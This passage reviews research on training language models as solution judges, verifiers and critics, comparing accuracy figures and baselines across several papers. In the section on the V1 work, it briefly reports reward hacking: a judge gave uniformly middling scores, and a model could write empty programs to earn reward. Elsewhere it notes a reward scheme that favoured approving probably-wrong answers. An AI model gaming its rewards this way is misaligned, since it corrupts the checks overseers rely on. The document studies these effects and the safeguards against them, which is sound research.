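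Both copies trained for 1,000 steps of 128 prompts each, but this made their budgets equal only in the number of updates. At each step, the judging copy wrote about 1,000 solutions and about 1,000 verdicts, while the solving copy wrote only the solutions. The judging copy also wasted fewer prompts. The solving copy learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, which happens 66% of the time if the model has a 5% chance of solving it. The filter removed such problems from the judging copy's training.

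The judging copy gave about a million verdicts on 128,000 solutions. By its eighth step, less than 1% of the way through training, it had judged more solutions than the 1,000 examples used for ThinkPRM. Only that early part of the run could show what brief training achieves. Chen and colleagues plot the progress of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and conclude that solving practice did not make it better at judging its own solutions, while judging practice improved both skills. But they give numerical judging accuracy only for the start and end of training, which shows how much judging improved but not how quickly.

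### Judging accuracy after each kind of training

For the main test, the models judged solutions to benchmark problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a much better solver than any of them. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 (+0.37) | 62.31 (+16.73) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.82 | 55.19 (−4.63) | 65.69 (+5.87) |
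| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.46 | 68.84 (+4.38) | 69.50 (+5.04) |

Training to judge solutions helped models of every size. Each model had trained only on judging its own solutions, but the benefit carried over to judging another model's work. Training to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the middle-sized model worse at it, as the out-of-distribution explanation predicts.

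The largest model doesn't fit that prediction. Solving practice helped it almost as much as judging practice did, and the 0.66-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the test contained about 1,500 solutions, each score would have a standard error of up to 1.2 points.

Even after a million verdicts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the smaller model lacked knowledge or capacity that practice did not supply. But training cut the gap between the smallest and largest models from 18.9 points to 7.2, so practice could fix most of the smallest model's disadvantage. Size mattered less in the ThinkPRM experiment, perhaps because those models had learned from R1's written reasoning before they practised judging.

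### What an indiscriminate judge would score

All of these comparisons depend on how many of the test solutions were right, which Chen and colleagues do not state. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. Accuracy ranges from 39.0% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students, to 94.1% on MATH-500. The benchmarks also differ greatly in size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and Minerva, a set of undergraduate science questions, has 272, according to *AlphaOne* (2025), while *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) uses 675 problems from OlympiadBench. If every problem counts equally, about 71% of the solutions would be right.

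A judge that approved everything would score about 71% if the test set was unfiltered, higher than any model in the table, but 50% if Chen and colleagues balanced the test set as they balanced the training data.

This uncertainty affects the result for the largest model most. On an unfiltered set, a judge that approved a random 95% of solutions would score

0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.05 = 68.9%

which is almost exactly what the 7-billion-parameter model scored after solving practice. Its gain could mean that it got better at spotting errors or just that it approved more solutions. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions would settle the question.

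The result for the smallest model is easier to interpret, because a coin flip scores 50% however many solutions are right. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.6%, so it must have failed to give usable verdicts or been wrong more often than right. It could therefore have gained the first 4.4 of its 16.7 points without any ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The largest model may not even have had an evaluation deficit on this test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* also reports solving scores for the untrained Qwen2.5 7B, which average about 50% with the same weighting. This average is its solve-and-compare floor, and right verdicts on problems that both models got wrong could raise its judging score to about 79%. Its actual judging score of 64.5% is in the middle of this range, so there is no firm reference level for calculating what share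 of the gap was closed.

### Verdicts combined with voting

Mirzaei's experiment with untrained Qwen2.5 models left open whether training would make their verdicts useful when added to a majority vote. Chen and colleagues tried this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It wrote many solutions to each problem and judged them all, and the researchers chose an answer by combining the votes with the verdicts. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, compared with voting alone:

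| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Trained to solve | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Trained to judge | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

With the benchmark sizes given above, the untrained model's verdicts cost it about 10 problems out of nearly 1,500, and the solving copy's verdicts cost it about 11. The judging copy's verdicts gained it about 16. (The 3.4 points on AIME amount to one problem.)

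These gains are small, but they are better evidence of improved judging than the main test's results, because approving more answers across the board doesn't help a judge choose between them. The judging copy must have learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones, and the solving copy apparently did not.

### Why judging practice improved solving

The judging copies also solved problems about as well as the solving copies, although they had never earned a reward for solving. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks:

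| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per solution, trained to solve | Tokens per solution, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues think that practice at judging taught the models to detect when their own reasoning was going wrong. A model that can do this corrects real errors and skips unnecessary checks, so its solutions become shorter without getting worse.

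To test this idea, they collected Qwen2.5 7B's solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as unfinished solutions containing errors, which each model then had to continue. The judging copy recovered from the errors and reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the solving copy. Solving practice helped only marginally.

But GPT-4.1 had planted these errors, and Tsui found that models can be better at catching outside errors than their own. The test also doesn't show that better error-catching raised the scores on ordinary problems.

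A simpler explanation is that training to judge included a lot of practice at solving. A solution's label depended only on its final answer, so the model could earn the reward by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This could also explain why the judging copy recovered well from planted errors, since a model used to solving problems from scratch would be less likely to trust the text it was given. Researchers could test this by counting how often the judging copy reworks the whole problem before giving its verdict, or by training it to reject solutions that have right answers but faulty steps, which comparing answers would not catch.

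The difference in length doesn't settle the matter either, because it is between two trained models. The solving copy's solutions may have grown while the judging copy's stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning for solving often makes a model write more. The 7-billion-parameter solving copy averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 10,240, so some of its solutions were probably cut off.

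The copy trained to solve was also a weak baseline. On MATH-500, its 7-billion-parameter version solved 70.9% of problems, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 77.1% for the same model untrained. In that paper, the untrained model averaged 37.2% over the six benchmarks, within two points of both trained copies. The two papers may have used different prompts and grading, particularly on Minerva, where their scores differ by about ten points. Still, the two kinds of training may look equally good partly because neither helped the largest model much.

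Chen and colleagues report the smallest model's majority-voting scores before and after training. Judging practice raised the score from 52.2% to 55.2% on MATH-500 and from 22.4% to 25.8% on OlympiadBench. Solving practice raised it to 54.2% and 23.4%, respectively. Improvements of two or three points are believable but modest for 1,000 steps of training.

### Training both skills together

Zhang and colleagues had found that their generative verifiers judged better when they also practised solving. Chen and colleagues asked whether practice at judging helps a model that is mainly learning to solve. They tried 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving, and also a schedule that alternated between the two. As a baseline they used the method from *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, which mixes both tasks within each step. The table gives average solving accuracy, in percent:

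| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in each step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating did best at two of the three sizes, by one or two points. Replacing the last 600 steps of judging practice with solving practice made almost no difference. The paper does not give judging accuracy for these combined runs.

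In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained solving and verifying together on programming problems, using tests to decide which programs were correct. Their judge compares two programs at a time and scores each from 1 to 10. Comparing pairs helped even before this training. When untrained judges scored programs one at a time, they often gave most of them the top score, in one case to 12 of 16. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose among 16 of its own programs for each competition problem in CodeContests, it solved 39.4% of the problems by scoring programs separately and 46.1% by comparing pairs. The model could already judge programs better than its separate scores suggested, which fits the out-of-distribution explanation.

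Singh and colleagues then trained the same model for 150 steps. For each problem, it wrote four programs and four verdicts, while a baseline trained only to solve wrote eight programs. The jointly trained model solved more problems on its first attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. A model trained to score programs one at a time did worse when choosing among 16, scoring 47.4% against 53.9% on the older LiveCodeBench version. These last two figures depend on both the quality of the programs and the quality of the choice, and the paper's main results do not include judging accuracy on its own.

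The judging reward needed two safeguards because it could rise without any improvement in judging. Without the first, the judge learned to give every program a middling score, which was never very wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore gave no reward unless a score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was within 0.2 of the truth. The second safeguard was to use only pairs with at least one correct program. With pairs of wrong programs, the model could write empty programs and earn a reward for correctly calling them wrong.

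The judge chose less well when it practised on programs the model had written before training than when it practised on the model's latest programs. Learning from an earlier solver's mistakes may leave a judge less prepared for the mistakes of a better one.

### Judging accuracy under joint training

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does report judging accuracy. It trained base versions of Qwen2.5 to solve a problem and then judge the answer in the same response. The models practised on the harder problems in the MATH training set, going through the set 16 times and making eight attempts at each problem per pass. The batch size and number of steps imply about 1.1 million verdicts, close to the number in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

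They compared this method with solving practice alone and with the method from *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which trains solving and judging as separate tasks in the same batch. Each model judged its own answers on five benchmarks. The last column shows the share of the model's answers that were wrong, which is the score it would have received by rejecting all of them. All figures are average percentages.

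| Model and training | Own answers correct | Judging accuracy | Score from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving only | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| 1.5B, *Trust, But Verify* | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 1.5B, FABSVer | 26.6 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 3B, solving only | 32.5 | 35.8 | 67.5 |
| 3B, *Trust, But Verify* | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 3B, FABSVer | 33.9 | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| 7B, solving only | 41.7 | 46.6 | 58.3 |
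| 7B, *Trust, But Verify* | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| 7B, FABSVer | 44.1 | 73.7 | 55.9 |

After solving practice alone, models judged their own answers with an accuracy only 3 to 5 points above the share that were correct, which is the score they would get by approving everything. If the 7-billion-parameter model accepted all its right answers, it rejected only about 8% of its wrong ones. Solving practice seems to leave models very lenient towards their own work. If this leniency extends to other models' work, it could explain why the 7-billion-parameter solving copy scored well on R1's solutions.

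Judging practice changed this greatly, but the raw gains exaggerate how well the models learned to judge. Switching from approving every answer to rejecting every answer would have added 52 points to the smallest model's score without any checking, almost as much as the 53 points FABSVer added. The smallest model also has the highest judging accuracy in the table because it is wrong most often, so rejecting its answers is usually right.

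The separate benchmarks give clearer evidence. On MATH-500, the smallest model got 56.8% of problems right, so giving every answer the same verdict would have scored at most 56.8%. The model judged 81.0% of its answers correctly, so it must have been able to tell some right answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it judged 91.7% correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored 95.4%.

Judging was worst on Minerva, the science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% there, while rejecting every answer would have scored 64.6%. It approved many answers that the benchmark marked wrong. The model may have had a knowledge deficit, lacking the science needed to find the errors, or the marking may have been too strict about how answers were written.

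### The early phase of joint training

Pan and colleagues tracked the rewards for solving and judging through training. At first the two rewards were nearly identical at every model size, because the models called almost all their answers correct. As the models solved more problems, that verdict was right more often, so the judging reward rose without any improvement in judging. The models began to pick out their own errors only later, as progress in solving slowed.

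Their reward scheme encouraged this. A right answer with a right verdict received a reward of 1, a right answer with a wrong verdict 0.5, a wrong answer with a right verdict 0.25, and a wrong answer with a wrong verdict 0. If the model estimates that its answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is *p* for a verdict of "correct" and 0.25 + 0.25*p* for "incorrect". The first is higher whenever *p* is above one third, so approving an answer yields a higher expected reward even when the model estimates that the answer is probably wrong, with *p* between one third and one half.

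The late start is therefore weak evidence that judging is slow to learn. Chen and colleagues used balanced labels, which removed the benefit of approving everything. A model trained on balanced labels might have begun to tell correct answers from incorrect ones sooner.

Pan and colleagues also found that the difference between the two rewards was smaller in larger models. They suggest that larger models had already learned more about judging in pretraining. The difference could also shrink because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that solves 27% of problems can score up to 73 points higher at judging than at solving, but one that solves 77% can score at most 23 points higher.

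Another result from Pan and colleagues suggests that the models needed to learn more than a new output format. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When they periodically replaced that reference with the current model, which let training move further, average judging accuracy rose by 1.7, 6.2 and 2.6 points at the three sizes. Learning only the form of a verdict should not have required such a large departure from the starting model. However, solving also improved, by between 0.6 and 1.5 points, so some of the extra change may have improved the models' mathematics.

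## Training critics to find and explain errors

A judge that only gives a verdict can be right without finding the error, for example by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. A critic also has to find and describe the error.

Guessing also works less well when a critic has to locate the error. A random guess at the first wrong step in a ten-step solution is right a tenth of the time, while a coin flip gets half of all verdicts right. A label that gives the first wrong step, or reports that there is none, carries up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict. Explanations are harder to score, because critics can describe the same error in different words or pick the right step for a bad reason. Most researchers therefore score only the location, or test whether a critique helps someone fix the answer.

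If format is the main obstacle, a model that can tell that an answer is wrong should also learn quickly to say why.

### Early critics

In the first large test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. The researchers also trained each model to write summaries and to predict whether a summary had flaws, so the critic had the same knowledge as the writer.

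To test whether the model's critiques were useful, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other people found the flaw 45% of the time when they could see the model's critiques and 27% of the time when they could not. The critiques these readers submitted were about as likely to be valid with the model's help as without it. A model with ordinary instruction training but no training on this task also wrote critiques that Saunders and colleagues found surprisingly helpful. The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than that model, but much less often than people did.

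They then compared how well a model detects that a summary is flawed with how well it describes the flaw. The gap between the two showed no clear sign of closing in larger models, so the researchers suspected that models have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". If so, a kind of format deficit remained even after training on a dataset with tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and ratings. But a model may also detect a bad summary from its style, without noticing a particular flaw it could describe.

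In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to computer code with CriticGPT. They measured how often it caught bugs, including ones that people had inserted on purpose.

### Critique training that improves solving

Researchers have also used critiques to train better solvers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o criticise the answers to 50,000 questions in WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational websites. They then trained base models of about 7 billion parameters to write the critique given the question and answer.

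In the main tests, the models solved problems and wrote no critiques. Training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 57.1%, while training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions raised it to 50.4%. With critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher, the score reached 52.0%.

None of this shows that the model became a better judge. The experiment that comes closest to testing this had the trained model check its own work. The model wrote a solution, criticised it in a separate step, and tried again if it rejected the solution, up to eight times. This procedure improves accuracy whenever later attempts are as good as the first and the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

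Self-criticism made almost no difference. With the sampling setting that gave the most varied attempts, the model solved 74.6% of MATH problems with self-criticism and 75.2% without it. On Minerva, the figures were 34.6% and 34.1%. The model's judgments of its own work were apparently close to useless, although Wang, Yue and Chen also found that new attempts sometimes introduced new errors. On a problem about how many pairs of one bowl and one glass are possible with four of each, the model approved a solution that answered 1 and rejected one that correctly answered 16.

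Training on 50,000 critiques did not produce a dependable judge, at least of the model's own answers. Errors in the training data may partly explain this, since the researchers checked 50 critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about a fifth of them.

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained on critiques of solutions to a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic each criticised every solution. They trained on 600 of the resulting 700 critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 27.3% to 42.2%, a gain of 15 points, or 10 if measured from the higher baseline in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the average to 22.9%.

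One problem about a sail can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. The method also gave mixed results on models that were already strong at reasoning, which would have had less unused ability to bring out. However, these are again scores for solving problems, and a sample critique in the paper is wrong. The solution it reviews correctly derives V³ = 2048 but then gives V as 12, although the cube root is about 12.7. According to the critique, substituting 12 into the formula gives the required 32 pounds, and the solution is completely correct. The formula actually gives 27. One example can't show how common such mistakes were, but it does show that solving can improve even when some of the training critiques are wrong.

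### Scores for finding the first error

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, measured error-finding directly. They noticed that small models' critiques mostly repeated a solution's own reasoning and then agreed with it. To train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct out of this habit, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size, to write 4,500 long critiques of solutions from PRM800K:

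1. The larger model criticised one step at a time.
2. It then criticised its own critique, or checked the step by a different method.
3. The researchers kept a solution only if the second round of verdicts matched the human label on every step.
4. The larger model merged both rounds into one critique, including any change of mind.

The second round mattered most for wrong steps. The first critique had missed the error in 14% of the wrong steps in the final dataset.

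After about 210 updates on these critiques, the smaller model was then trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. One version used 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, and another used 14,200 automatically labelled solutions. The researchers made the automatic labels much as in GenPRM, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to continue the solutions. They labelled a step as the first error if every continuation from that step and all later steps failed, while most continuations from earlier steps succeeded.

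The table shows F1 scores, using ProcessBench's definition. The average covers six test sets, including the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Critic | Average | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | MATH | Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | 42.9 | 36.6 | 25.9 |
| After 4,500 critiques | 54.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 43.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 63.5 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 53.5 |
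| Then reinforcement learning, human labels | 67.1 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, untrained | 54.6 | 72.2 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no critique training | 63.4 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 46.8 |

Training on the 4,500 critiques produced 20 of the 33 points gained in the best version, a fast improvement that still left room for more. After this supervised stage, the model's average score was almost exactly the same as its teacher's, so the quality of the teacher's critiques may have limited its progress. Their results still differed by subject, with the student scoring 9 points higher on MATH, which supplied its training problems, and 13 points lower on school arithmetic.

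Reinforcement learning with automatic labels then added 9.4 points without any more writing from the teacher. The labels depended on known final answers and on whether the student's own base model could finish solutions. If the solutions had about ten steps each, all 14,200 labels contained at most about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. Most of what the critic used to find errors must therefore have come from its original training or from the earlier critiques.

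However, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about as well as the version trained with automatic labels, despite having no critique training. Its training on long reasoning, with frequent checking and backtracking, seems to have brought much of the same benefit. The untrained Qwen model may have lacked the habit of checking steps at length, which is useful for more than critiques. Critique training still made a difference on the hardest problems, where the best trained critic scored 10 points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yang and colleagues did not report how the untrained Qwen model performed with worked examples in its prompt, so part of the first 20 points might not have required training.

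F1 also doesn't measure the explanation. The paper's main example of a good critique concerns four consecutive positive even integers, starting at *x*, whose sum is a perfect square *y*². The solution claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model accepts this step, while the trained critic rejects it and argues that *y* only has to be even. Yang and colleagues mark this step as the error, so the critic gets full credit for locating it.

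But the critic's explanation is wrong because it leaves out the condition that the integers had to be even. Substituting y = 2k into 4x + 12 = y² gives x = k² − 3. For *x* to be even, *k* must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The solution's claim is therefore true, although the solution can fairly lose marks for not justifying it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the critiques were useful by asking solvers to revise answers the critic had rejected. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 77.0% to 82.0% with the trained critic and fell to 76.2% with the untrained one, so a critic can help a solver much larger than itself. But this gain could come entirely from better verdicts, because a solver told only that its answer is wrong may succeed on a second try.

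### What a stronger teacher adds

The DeepCritic student learned from critiques written by a larger model. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training a model on its own critiques. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote solutions to mathematics problems and then criticised them, and the researchers kept only the critiques that agreed with the known answers. They trained one copy of the model on these critiques and another on critiques written by R1, the much larger model from which it was distilled. The best mix of self-written critiques contained 1,000 that corrected a wrong solution and 500 that confirmed a right one.

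The critics then reviewed answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, of which 7 were right. These counts come from the percentages in the paper:

| Critic | Right answers after review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Trained on its own critiques | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on R1's critiques | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Trained on its own critiques, then reinforcement learning | 15 | 9 | 1 |

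Training on self-written critiques added four right answers over the untrained critic, and training on R1's critiques added six. By this estimate, the stronger teacher accounts for a third of the gain. But a difference of two problems could easily be chance, and the two copies each solved 60.2% of AIME problems on their own. In the last row, a strong model such as GPT-4o scored the critiques during reinforcement learning, so that row does not count as self-teaching.

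Before critique training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended with 6 right answers out of 30. It solves 55.6% of these problems on its own, so it would have ended with about 17 if it had ignored the answers under review and solved every problem again. Training on its own critiques closed about 37% of the gap between those two scores, and training on R1's critiques closed about 56%. Part of the gap may have been a format problem. The training prompt asked only whether a solution was correct, and if the test used the same wording, the untrained model could have rejected an answer without offering a new one.

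A model can also correct an answer without finding the error in it. In the DeepCritic experiments, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often kept going after the first mistake and produced the right answer itself, despite instructions to stop. Some of the corrected answers here probably also came from solving the problem from scratch.

How well the critiques suited the model mattered more than who wrote them. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the short WebInstruct critiques from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. The same critiques had greatly improved base models that did not tend to reason at length, but they may have weakened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's existing tendency to do so.

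### A teacher that can see the solution

Self-written critiques are limited because filtering can only keep those the model could already write. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by showing the teacher a correct solution. They argue that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution by itself but can when it also sees a correct one, because it then only has to compare the two. Training teaches the model to give the same feedback without seeing the correct solution.

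The teacher and the student start as the same model. For a problem *x* and an attempted solution *y*, the student gives a verdict and written feedback with probabilities V_θ(· | x, y). The teacher has the reference solution *y\** in its prompt, so its probabilities are V\*(· | x, y, y\*). Training then works in three steps:

1. A solver writes an attempt, and the student writes feedback on it without seeing the reference.
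2. At each point in the student's text, both models assign probabilities to the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over tokens drawn from P. The divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. Suppose the student has written "The mistake is in step" and gives "2" a probability of 70%, while the teacher, which can see the reference, gives 90% to "4". Training moves probability from "2" to "4". The full objective also includes reinforcement learning on the verdict:

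L = L_distil + λ · L_verdict

L_distil is the average divergence over attempts, and λ sets the weight of the verdict term.

Wu and Raghunathan also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on teacher-written feedback, but it brought no improvement. They think this is because the student only practised continuing the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own, and one unusual phrase or early mistake puts it in a situation that training never covered. Comparing probabilities along the student's own text teaches it what to do after its own mistakes.

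This is a plausible account of one result, and the researchers do not claim that imitation always does worse. The verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained learned well by imitating reasoning written with access to a reference solution, but they had far more data and a different teacher. The ThinkPRM models learned from only 1,000 chains, which were written without a reference solution. Imitation may be harder when the teacher's text depends on information the student doesn't have. A student that copies "the correct count is 48" learns to state a number without working it out.

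### Results on hard problems

To test the trained verifier, Wu and Raghunathan put it in a loop with a solver. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or gave feedback, and the solver revised it, for up to 20 rounds. The problems were ones that Qwen3-8B found difficult. It had solved the "hard" group in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and the "hardest" group in none. The science problems came from SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The table gives the percentage solved:

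| Solver and verifier | Mathematics, hardest | Mathematics, hard | Science, hardest | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no verifier | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Wu and Raghunathan say accuracy in mathematics roughly doubled, but that can only be true of the hardest group of problems, since accuracy on the hard group rose by a third. The larger models made one attempt per problem, while the loop could produce 21 solutions and 20 rounds of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller system is more efficient.

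Rewarding only the verdict helped slightly, so training the model to accept or reject was not enough. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to solve problems until it stopped improving was also only marginally better at verifying than the original, while the new training still brought substantial gains. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in their smaller models, and with the out-of-distribution explanation.

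These scores also measure solving, but three results suggest that the verifier got better at recognizing correct solutions rather than just rejecting more. Rejecting more could have raised the scores, because most attempts at these problems are wrong, so a verifier that rejected almost everything would usually be right and would give the solver more chances. At the same acceptance rate, however, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be right. Verdict-only practice offered the same incentive to reject but achieved little. The trained verifier also helped when it chose among independent attempts, where rejecting everything would be no better than picking at random.

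To measure the value of the feedback alone, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with true ones. In the baseline condition, the solver received only the sentence "Your solution appears to be incorrect." Feedback from the untrained verifier improved accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points over this baseline, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2. So the untrained verifier already provided more than half of the benefit of written feedback when it didn't have to decide which solutions to reject. It could give useful feedback on wrong solutions, but often failed to recognise that they were wrong.

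The trained verifier's explanations are still uneven. One problem is to find how often (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4 when a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The untrained verifier rejected a wrong answer of 54, but then concluded in its explanation that 54 was correct. The trained one also rejected it and correctly pointed to missing cases of divisibility, but the cases it listed included an impossible one, where "two factors are even (but not both divisible by 2)". In another example, the trained verifier called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gave the correct time as 140 hours.

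### What the reference supplied

A reference solution that helps immediately is a sign of a knowledge deficit. Qwen3-8B could rarely or never solve these problems, so the reference supplied information it lacked. But training also helped the verifier with new mathematics problems for which it had no reference, even though the researchers had removed test problems that closely resembled those used in training. This suggests that missing knowledge was not the verifier's only deficit.

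A reader can spot many flaws without knowing the correct solution, which probably explains the transfer. In one of the paper's examples, a solver assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral. In another, it takes the limit of a sequence to be the plain average of its first 2,020 terms, although every later term is an average of the terms just before it. The untrained verifier accepted both solutions and the trained one rejected both, so the model probably had enough mathematics to doubt these steps before training but did not use it, which is a format deficit in the broad sense.

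Another possibility is that the verifier became a better solver by absorbing some of the mathematics in the reference solutions through the teacher's feedback. In science, the same facts can recur across questions, so it may have learned facts from the references that it needed in the test. Wu and Raghunathan do not report how well the verifier solves problems before and after training, or how many examples it trained on, so their result can't show that a little training is enough.

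They also don't report how often the model finds the first error with and without a reference solution, although their method depends on that difference. The accuracy with a reference would be an unusually good target for measuring how much of the gap training closes, because it shows how well the model can compare and explain when it has the facts it needs. If training without references brought the model close to that accuracy on new problems, format would explain most of the deficit. If the model stayed far below it, the remaining gap would be due to problems the model can't solve.

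Verifier size also seems to matter. After the same kind of training, a 4-billion-parameter verifier brought the solver to 26.4% on hard mathematics problems, almost matching the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. A 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reached only 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model probably has a capacity deficit, since it missed most of the gain the same training gave a model little more than twice its size.

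## Fine-tuned judges and whether their skill carries over

Verifiers and critics mostly work on problems that have right answers. Developers also need judges for open-ended answers, such as emails, advice and explanations. These judges usually choose the better of two answers or score each one, and the label they have to match is often a preference from a person or a stronger model. A judge can't determine that preference by solving the task and comparing answers, so there is no solve-and-compare floor and no natural reference level for the share of gap closed. A judge can also learn one set of preferences without getting better at judging anything else.

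### JudgeLM and 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, measured how a judge's accuracy grows with the amount of training. They took 105,000 requests, collected answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and explain the scores. They then trained Vicuna models of three sizes on up to 100,000 of these judgments. The table shows how often each trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on which answer was better, or that the two were equal, in percent:

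| Size of judge | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| 13B | 80.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| 33B | 85.4 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 |

Before training, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions, so it could have agreed with GPT-4 on at most 23%. The first 3,500 training examples raised agreement to 80.6%, and the next 96,500 added only 5.3 points. A format deficit would produce this pattern, although much of the first gain came from the model giving scores at all.

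The later gains are harder to explain as learning the output format, because agreement was still rising at 100,000 examples for every model size, long after the judges had learned to write two scores. The judges may have been learning GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 labeled both the training data and this test. Model size also mattered more than the amount of training data. The largest judge did better with 3,500 examples than the smallest did with 100,000.

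Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter judge lacked knowledge by giving it a reference answer in both training and testing. With 3,500 examples, agreement rose from 75.9% to 80.2%. Part of that gain may come from the labels, because GPT-4 rejudged the pairs with the reference and changed many of its scores.

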